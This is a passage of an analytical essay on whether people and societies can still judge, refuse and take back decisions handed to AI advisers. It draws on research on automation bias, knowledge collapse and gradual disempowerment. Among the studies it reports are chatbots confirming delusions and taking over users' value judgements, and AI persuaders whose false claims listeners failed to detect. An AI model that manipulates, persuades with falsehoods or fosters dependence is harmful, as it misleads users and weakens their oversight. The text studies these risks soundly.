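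Economists have studied early retirees, a much larger group of people who stop doing demanding work. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and eleven other European countries. Where pension rules encouraged early retirement, people remembered fewer words from a list. Because the rules apply to everyone, whatever their memory, Rohwedder and Willis argued that retirement was causing the decline, rather than the reverse.

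Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello later pointed out that older people in the countries with early retirement had also spent fewer years at school, which could account for part of the difference. Norma Coe and colleagues estimated the effect of retirement using the special offers that some American employers make to get staff to retire early, and found no clear harm to the thinking of white-collar workers and possibly a benefit for blue-collar workers. The effect may depend on the job people leave and what they do afterwards, and it's too uncertain to serve as a warning about AI.

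Retirement also differs from machine management because it takes away a person's boss and list of tasks, leaving them to decide how to spend every day. Under machine management, Ana might keep her job but lose most of the decisions outside it. A word-recall test is a poor measure of whether she could go back to making those decisions herself.

Better evidence would require testing people repeatedly while they live with AI systems that manage their choices. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that companies' usage records show what people do with AI, but not whether they could do it alone. Fan proposes linking those records, with users' consent, to independent tests, and varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. The same method could be used to study how people manage household money. One group would have an AI adviser that decides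 for them, a second would have one that asks for their own choice first, and a third would have no adviser. All three groups would manage their money alone for one month each year.

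## Whether people under AI guidance can still spot errors and refuse

Chloe can refuse the wrong car because she knows it has to fit her mother's wheelchair. But Ana may not be able to tell a bad pension fund from a good one, so she could accept bad advice for years even if she always had the legal and technical means to refuse it.

### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Engineers hand a job to a machine but keep a human operator on duty in case it fails. The operator spends most of her time watching the machine work properly, so she gets out of practice and loses track of what it is doing. When the machine does fail, the operator has to take over, often in unusually difficult conditions.

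Mitchell and colleagues argue that this irony applies to AI agents too. A user who is asked to approve each step an agent takes can develop "approval fatigue" and keep clicking "yes" without paying much attention. They also cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its tests, a shortcut people keep using because it usually works.

A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over better evidence. People may act on a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In an older study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

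People can also refuse too often. Suppose Ana receives 100 recommendations a year, and accepting a bad one costs her $1,000 while refusing a good one costs her $100. The last column compares her refusals with accepting every recommendation.

| | Bad recommendations | Bad ones she refuses | Good ones she refuses | Value of her refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | 5 | 60% | 10% | +$2,050 |
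| No judgement | 5 | 20% | 20% | −$900 |
| Good judgement, better adviser | 1 | 60% | 10% | −$390 |

With good judgement, Ana avoids three bad recommendations on average, which saves her $3,000, and turns down 9.5 good ones, which costs her $950. With no judgement, she refuses good and bad advice equally often, and being able to refuse does her more harm than good. The last row is closest to Bainbridge's irony. Ana's judgement is as good as ever, but the adviser makes so few mistakes that she would do better to stop checking. If she stops, she gets out of practice and always accepts the remaining bad recommendation. That might be fine if the mistake costs her $1,000, but not if it costs $50,000.

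### How often people accept wrong advice

Recent experiments suggest that people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's are fairly unlikely to abandon a correct answer because of wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The advice therefore introduced more errors than it corrected, although that balance depends on how often the experiment's AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

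*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. People switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was significantly more common than accepting wrong advice. Researchers call this "algorithm aversion", so refusing AI advice is not always a sign of good judgement.

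These results are mildly reassuring, but in everyday use, people often ask a chatbot for the answer before they have one of their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer a question or say that they didn't know. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know", even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on their accuracy, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so they must have given up some answers they knew or could have worked out. They also felt more confident.

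This is a serious problem for a right to refuse. Someone who says "I don't know" has noticed that she can't tell good advice from bad, so she may ask somebody else or wait, while someone who is confidently wrong has no reason to do either. Rewarding people for accuracy led them to ask for advice less often, admit ignorance a little more and give more correct answers, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI.

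The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The extra clicks in Sunstein's moderately paternalistic engine could therefore discourage people from correcting its mistakes.

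### Knowing whether the system helps

People may also want to refuse a whole system rather than one recommendation. To decide sensibly, they need to know whether they do better with or without it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers working on software projects they had known for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their time by 19%.

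The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. But even at the low end, AI was slowing the programmers down while they thought it was saving them time, and they were experts doing familiar work. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were also wrong, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR, the research organisation where Becker and his colleagues measure what AI systems can do, began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that ten programmers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result rules out no effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

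The main reason is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Some of this reluctance is surely reasonable, because people held back the tasks where they expected AI to save the most time. But it also shows how quickly people can become unwilling to work without a tool, even when they have the option and are offered $50 an hour.

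METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The survey suggests that people's sense of their own productivity is still unreliable now that the tools are better, though it did not measure the real gain.

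Something similar may happen when people judge their own answers. *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, a study by Fernandes and colleagues, examines a disconnect between how well people perform with AI and how well they understand that performance. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) attributes this disconnect to users who trust a single AI output without checking it. People could mistake A, their score with the system, for what they could achieve alone, and so see no need to practise.

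### What people hand over to Claude

Experiments assign people tasks, so they may miss what happens when people bring their own problems to a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could "disempower" someone. They define this in terms of the person's beliefs, values and actions. For example, a woman deciding whether to support a building project might come to believe that a forest is scrubland. She might accept the AI's judgement that jobs matter more than trees, although that doesn't reflect what she really values. Or she might know what she thinks but send an AI-written letter that expresses a different view.

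A language model rated the conversations for each of these risks. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the paper. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

| Risk | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
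| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at the rate Sharma and colleagues reported, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Most experiments, however, test people on tasks with right answers rather than on the personal questions where these risks were more common.

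Claude seldom pushed users. They asked it "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and rarely objected to its answers. Some asked for the exact words to send to a partner and sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one complaint was that the message "wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. Ratings fell below average when users had apparently acted against their own values and regretted it. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them, still rated the conversations above average, as one would expect if they hadn't noticed the error. A company that judged its chatbot by these ratings would count some of its worst conversations as successes, and the users in them would have no reason to opt out.

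The method mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what somebody did next or what she values. Signs of actual distortion were much rarer, at 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot. The study also analysed each conversation alone, so it can't follow one person as she hands over more and more decisions. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the group of people leaving ratings may have changed.

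The accuracy check is also weaker than it seems, so readers shouldn't rely much on the exact rates. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, from "none" to "severe". A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level in all but the severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately don't measure ability. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on her values. On this view, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost nothing that matters. That seems right, but it means the study would not detect a user's fading judgement as long as Claude kept giving her advice that suited her.

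### Advisers that persuade

So far the adviser has only made a suggestion. It could also argue for it, and AI systems have become very good at this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

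Practising against the AI didn't help the debaters much. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what it would have said, they gained one point, which could be due to chance. This doesn't prove that people can't learn to argue like an AI, since the Go professionals who learned from superhuman programs had years to do so. But part of the AI's advantage is its writing speed, which people can't copy. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

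The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version about 12. Making more claims was associated with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were true. Listeners were also very bad at detecting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

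Whether Ana uses an opt-out depends on her own opinion of the recommendation, and a persuasive adviser can change that opinion. Suppose she dislikes a fund because it charges 1% a year. The adviser gives her twenty reasons why the fee is worth paying, and she agrees. She can still refuse the fund, but she no longer wants to. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

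Ana's agreement is little evidence of whether the fund is any good, because she'd probably find unsound arguments about as convincing as sound ones. A defender could say that she changed her mind as people ought to, by hearing better arguments, and that's true if the arguments are sound.

The danger may be smaller than these results suggest. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for about 14 minutes, and they had less at stake than someone choosing a pension. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That fading helps protect a voter who talks to a chatbot in spring and votes in autumn, but it wouldn't help Ana, who can move her savings while she is still convinced. In a separate experiment, an AI raised immediate donations to charity by about 21 pence out of a possible £1,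 while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

Ana could ask a second AI to argue against the first. This would restore some of the disagreement she would get from her mother and her friend, though she would still have to judge between two very persuasive advisers. It would not help if both AIs came from companies that profit from the same fund.

### What the law secures

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

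If a bank's software turns Ana down for a loan, the right to object and have a person review the decision is valuable, but she still has to work out whether she has grounds to object. The reviewer may also simply accept the software's score. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed a related gap by ruling that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. No similar rule covers people who rely heavily on advice about their own lives. If software recommends a fund and Ana taps "accept", the decision counts as hers, even if she has accepted every recommendation for ten years without reading one.

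The EU's AI Act gets closer to protecting ability. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. A bank would therefore break the rules if it gave the job to someone who couldn't recognise a bad decision, even if that person could override the system.

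However, these duties protect the overseer's ability, not Ana's. A chatbot that helps her choose a pension fund probably wouldn't count as high-risk. It's also unclear whether overseers can do what the Act expects. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically meet the requirements at every decision, and people who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. The duties also don't apply yet, because an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

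China has gone further in regulating the relationship between a chatbot and its user. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents as the date approached. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and make it easy to leave. Providers were also forbidden to make dependence a design goal under the draft.

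An easy exit protects only the option to leave. The provisions on dependence are more interesting, because someone who feels she can't get through the day without a chatbot isn't really able to leave it, even if the exit button is prominent. But they deal with emotional dependence, and a user could feel no attachment to her AI financial adviser, take regular breaks from it, and still be unable to tell when it was wrong.

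In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that designers have a duty not only to give people a way to take back control, but also to maintain or restore their capacity to use it. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data. They point out that people usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but may still not have enough time to do so when the system fails.

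A law could require providers to check whether users can still spot errors and refuse bad advice. Airports already test security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording who spots them. With Ana's consent, her adviser could occasionally recommend an obviously overpriced fund, and cancel the purchase if she accepted it. After a year, she would know how many bad recommendations she had refused.

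## Whether a society run by AI could take its affairs back

Suppose a country's tax office lets AI systems assess every return for twenty years, and parliament then votes to give the work back to people. The vote is the collective version of Ana refusing a fund. To carry it out, the office needs staff who can assess a return and someone who knows the current rules well enough to train them. Parliament also needs enough power to make whoever runs the systems comply. Whether people could take back control is a question for any arrangement they are supposed to be able to end. This excludes Goertzel's Nanny, which would hand over to a smarter machine.

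### Losing influence without losing ability

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in each. No AI system has to rebel or plot. The argument goes like this:

1. Markets, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
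2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, the systems need people less, and the deliberate acts lose much of their force too.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
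5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to pay for people's work. A café sells Ana coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because an employer needs her. If AI took over her job, she might still live on dividends or a basic income, and might even be richer than before. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" to describe people living well while a shrinking share of the economy responds to what they want. In a worse version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities.

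The argument about the state is similar. A government that relies on taxes from wages needs healthy, educated workers, so it has a selfish reason to look after them. One that relied mainly on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to. Oil offers a rough comparison. Several governments that rely on oil revenue are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is. Good institutions can apparently survive a change in the source of revenue, at least if they are in place beforehand.

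People can lose bargaining power without getting worse at anything. If a hospital's nurses go on strike today, the hospital has to negotiate because it can't treat patients without them. If robots could do the nursing, the same strike would put little pressure on the hospital, even if every nurse were exactly as skilled as before (U1 = U0).

In practice, ability would probably decline as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. This makes replacement more likely, because fewer people can do the work. They also expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to companies that don't.

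The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, but no historical case tests it. They admit that the importance of human participation is hard to see because it has never been absent. One obvious objection is that rich democracies spend enormous sums on retired people, who do little paid work. Retired people vote, and most younger people expect to be old one day, which suggests that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. But retired people have always shared a country with workers on whom the state depended, so nobody knows how well votes would protect a population with no workers.

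### How good advice could shrink shared knowledge

A society that kept its power over AI systems would still have to know enough to manage without them. The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how that knowledge could disappear.

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. To choose a fund, Ana has to understand fees and shares, and also how soon she'll need the money. When she studies, she learns about both. What she learns about her own situation helps only her. The general knowledge goes into a common pool for later generations, as when a programmer posts the solution to a rare bug on a public forum. Ana adds so little to the pool that she ignores her contribution when she decides how hard to study.

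An AI adviser tells Ana about her own situation. Learning about it was her main reason for studying, so she studies less and adds less to shared knowledge.

Let K be the precision of shared knowledge (one divided by the variance of people's errors). Each period it changes as follows:

K(next) = 1 / (d + 1/(K + cNe))

Here e is the effort each person makes, N is the number of people who pool what they learn, and c is how much a unit of effort adds. The uncertainty added each period by changes in the world, such as new diseases and new kinds of investment, is d. Suppose d is 0.05, K is 4, and people's effort adds 1. Then K(next) = 1/(0.05 + 1/5) = 4, so people learn just enough to keep up. If they permanently halved their effort, K would settle at about 2.9. If they stopped learning, it would fall to 1.3 after ten periods and keep falling.

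A fixed cut in effort therefore shrinks shared knowledge without destroying it. For a collapse, effort has to keep falling as knowledge falls. With one constant set to 1, people choose the effort e at which

e^(1/r) = w × P(K) × p(b + e + a)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is its benefit. P(x) is the probability that an estimate with precision x is close enough to the truth, and p(x) is how much a little more precision would raise that probability. Here b is what a person knows about her own situation without effort, a is the AI's accuracy, and w is the value of getting both parts of the decision right. When K is low, P(K) is also low and studying is hardly worthwhile, because knowing when she'll need her money doesn't help if she doesn't know what a fund is. Studying is also less worthwhile when a is high, because the AI has already supplied most of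 what she would find out.

The remaining parameter, r, measures how strongly people react to a change in the reward for effort. If r is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge, but as long as a society has a little knowledge left, that knowledge recovers to a stable positive level. If r is above 4, knowledge that falls below a tipping point declines towards zero, and once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, this happens however much people knew at the start.

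The table shows the long-run results for invented numbers (r = 5, d = 0.05, b = w = 1, and cN = 12,000).

| AI accuracy (a) | Judges own situation correctly | Judges general facts correctly | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 68% | nearly 100% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 97% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 81% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 0% | 0% |

A moderately accurate adviser makes people better off, but a slightly more accurate one eventually leaves them much worse off. The adviser with an accuracy of 0.8 gives the best personal advice in the table, but nobody has the general knowledge to use it. With these numbers, people's general judgement takes about 50 periods to fall to 70% and hundreds more to approach zero, so a society that was paying attention would have time to react.

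No one in the model is biased, lazy or deceived. Everyone, including Ana, is right to study less given what the others are doing. Each of their decisions would pass Sunstein's test of whether people are better off by their own judgment.

### How much the model proves

The total collapse depends on the assumption that effort responds very strongly to reward. With r above 4, people whose reward for learning halved would cut their effort by about 94% or more (1 − 1/2⁴). Many people learn because their profession requires it or because they are curious, and they would probably cut back much less. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the original paper doesn't estimate this response, which they expect to differ between fields.

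Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that knowledge of one's own situation is useless without general knowledge, and that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They relax the second assumption in an extension where AI makes discoveries, as it can in games and mathematical proofs. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. AI seems to have added to what people know about Go, since professionals improved after studying superhuman programs.

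Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so nobody carries knowledge forward. This is a fair objection for skills that people learn from one another in person, but each generation in the model does inherit the whole pool of knowledge. The pool loses value because the world changes, and knowledge passed down by a grandmother would go out of date for the same reason.

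The best evidence that people are contributing less to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that activity there fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be working out fewer problems for themselves, or they may be thinking as much as before but in private chats and company documents, where the knowledge still exists but outsiders can't use it. If they spend the time AI saves them on harder problems and share the answers, shared knowledge could even grow.

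Acemoglu and colleagues derive a remedy for the case with a tipping point. A regulator would permanently cap the accuracy of AI advice. If shared knowledge had already fallen too low, the regulator would first suspend the advice until that knowledge recovered. This isn't paternalism in Dworkin's sense, because it would make Ana's adviser worse in order to protect other people, including later generations. It would still be very hard to defend to a patient who got a worse diagnosis because of it, and Kallel and El Louadi consider it politically infeasible.

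They prefer to strengthen the ways people pool what they have checked. In the model, better pooling always makes people better off and raises the accuracy at which collapse occurs. That threshold is about 0.78 in the example above, but would be 0.23 if a tenth as many people pooled their knowledge.

### What governments have handed over

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders and free them completely from corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. Diella had started as a chatbot that helped people get official documents online. It now had the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence, and an avatar in traditional dress addressed parliament by video.

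In practice, Diella's role has been much more modest. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* noted early on that Diella would not have sole charge of procurement. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that, a year after the appointment, an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. The government had never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition had taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

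In November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message from the avatar (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, which would soon join Diella. But he said that, contrary to the original plan, anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand (Albeu, *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*). In an undated notice from the government's press agency, the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement is the autumn of the following year (MIA, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*). So Albania seems to have handed over very little that it would need to take back.

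The case shows that when a machine replaces officials, the people who run the machine gain influence. Prosecutors accuse managers at the state agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders in exchange for bribes. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this. But if Diella were to award contracts, a corrupt manager at that agency would be well placed to influence the results.

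Governments have handed real decisions to much simpler software. From 2016 Australia ran an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, that claimed money back from people on welfare. It assumed that people had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who made A$26,000 in six months of work and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were claiming benefits. The government conceded in court in 2019 that it could not lawfully establish a debt this way, and in 2020 it agreed to repay hundreds of thousands of people.

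With Robodebt, a society took a decision back from a machine, although the system wasn't AI. This took more than three years, even though anyone with a set of payslips could find the mistake. It was possible because welfare lawyers and journalists could still do the calculation themselves, and because a court could overrule the government. If no official or lawyer could reproduce a system's reasoning, the same mistake might last much longer.

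### Warnings, reserves and rivals

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. One reply is that people wouldn't need to devise one alone. If AI advisers were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their users wanted, they would warn people who were losing control and help them keep it.

This is a good reason to expect people to know about the problem, but a weaker reason to expect them to solve it. An honest adviser could tell a factory owner that replacing workers with AI reduces everyone's influence over the economy, and add that her factory will go bankrupt if she is the only one who refuses. Ana's adviser could explain the knowledge-collapse model and still be right that her own studying would make no difference. A warning is much more useful to someone who can act for everybody, such as a parliament that can tax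 automation or pay people to share what they learn. Aligned AI might also help governments negotiate and enforce agreements, which would deal with the factory owner's problem directly, but only while governments still had the power to enforce them.

Another reply is that a society can keep skills in reserve, as it does soldiers. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, then brought the course back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. The Academy could revive the course fairly easily because plenty of people still knew how to navigate this way.

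A society can recover faster if it has a larger reserve of people who can still do the work unaided. Suppose the tax office needs 1,000 assessors, and each person who can assess a return unaided can train two more per year. The number of assessors then triples every year. A reserve of 100 people reaches 900 in two years and passes 1,000 early in the third, while a reserve of 10 takes a little over four years. With no reserve, the office would have to train assessors from old manuals or have the AI teach them.

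The knowledge-collapse model also supports this reply. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the Stone Center's summary of the research, says that in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it. The people in reserve need enough practice, though, and regular days without AI may not have been enough for the Polish colonoscopy doctors. A reserve also costs money every year and appears to produce nothing, so it's easy to cut from a budget. It would help the tax office find assessors, but it wouldn't help parliament overrule a company that refused to switch its systems off.

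A society might also avoid depending on any one manager. If several companies' systems ran different hospitals or tax regions, people could compare them and drop the worst, and no single failure would affect everyone. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers some theoretical support. In its model, AI systems pool what people believe and feed it back to them, and replacing specialised local systems with a single global one worsens people's learning in at least one respect.

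Competition protects people well against a bad AI manager but does little to stop AI management in general. According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition is the main reason companies hand over decisions. Ten rival systems could keep each other's prices down and their advice accurate while people's share of the decisions fell to almost nothing. Competition would help more if one of the competitors were a hospital or a tax region that people still ran, because it would preserve their skills and provide a standard of comparison. Such a hospital would probably need public money to survive.

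### How experts rank the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks, including the loss of human agency. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in late 2025 and covered harm over the next five years.

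The experts ranked loss of human agency below the five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm: dangerous capabilities (such as deception and cyber-offence), competitive races between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five of them more than 10%. Loss of agency was not among those five, so their average estimate for it lies between 5% and 10%. A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights.

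These percentages are averages of people's opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The ratings also cover only five years, so an expert who is certain that AI will displace people from the economy over thirty years could still rate the damage by 2030 as small. The risks also overlap, since the centralisation of power, which did make the top five, is one way most people could lose influence over their society.

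Companies would make many of the decisions that lead to gradual disempowerment, but few of them discuss it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. It estimates that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge no AI risks, and it found almost none that mentioned the centralisation of power.

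## Machine management and cognitive enhancement compared

A society that doubts it could take back control of its affairs from AI might prefer to make people capable enough to run things themselves. Whether enhancement could do that depends heavily on the method. Methods range from a year of school to mind uploading, so the table separates those people can use now from those that don't exist yet.

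| | Machine management | Enhancement available now | Merging with AI, or uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Minutes for an adviser, unknown for a Nanny | Hours for a drug, a year for extra schooling, about 20 years for embryo selection | Unknown |
| Size of effect | Often large, while the system works | Usually a few IQ points or less | Possibly enormous |
| Reversibility | Easy for a new user, hard for a society that has lost its skills | Drugs wear off, but a child can't change her genes | Perhaps none |
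| Who controls it | The company or government running the system, every day | Users, parents and schools, mostly at the start | Whoever maintains the hardware and software |
| Who gets it | Nearly anyone with a phone | Most children get schooling, but few couples can afford embryo selection | Probably a few people at first |
| Effect on unaided ability | Lower in some studies, unchanged or higher in others | Slightly higher | Hard to define once the machine is part of the person |
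| If it goes wrong | One error can reach every user at once | Mostly harms one person, possibly for life | Someone's values could change without her noticing |

Management has by far the larger immediate effect. In the invented pension example, Ana scores 60 at first, 85 with an adviser, and 45 without it once she depends on it. Embryo selection adds an estimated 2.4 IQ points. It's too late for Ana, who is 30, but if the test measured only intelligence and its scores varied as much as IQ scores do, someone just like her from a selected embryo would score about 62. That person would outscore Ana whenever the adviser was unavailable, but Ana would score higher on average if it was available for more than about 44% of her decisions.

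Management is also cheaper than enhancement. At current prices, a couple selecting embryos pays roughly $21,000 to $83,000 for each expected IQ point, while many chatbots are free. But enhancement leaves people with more control, because nobody can revise what Ana learned at school, whereas a company can make nightly changes to how her adviser ranks funds.

Mistakes also differ in how far they spread and whether they can be repaired. A faulty update could harm ten million users overnight, but the company could repair it within a day if somebody noticed. A mistake in an embryo's score affects one child, but nobody can repair it, and her parents may not find out for 20 years. If most clinics used the same faulty score, it would affect a whole generation.

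In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 58% of AI experts expected AI to make people in the United States better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected people to get worse. But someone who expects people to decide well with AI and badly without it could reasonably answer "better", so these figures are weak evidence about unaided ability.

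### A child from an embryo selected in 2026

If a couple selects an embryo in December 2026, the child should be born around September 2027 and turn 20 in 2047. AI's capabilities by then are very uncertain.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

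In August the AI Futures Project added a calculation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He thinks the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028. The present speed-up is a rough guess, based partly on surveys of employees, who may overestimate it. But even a speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would give a date in spring 2030.

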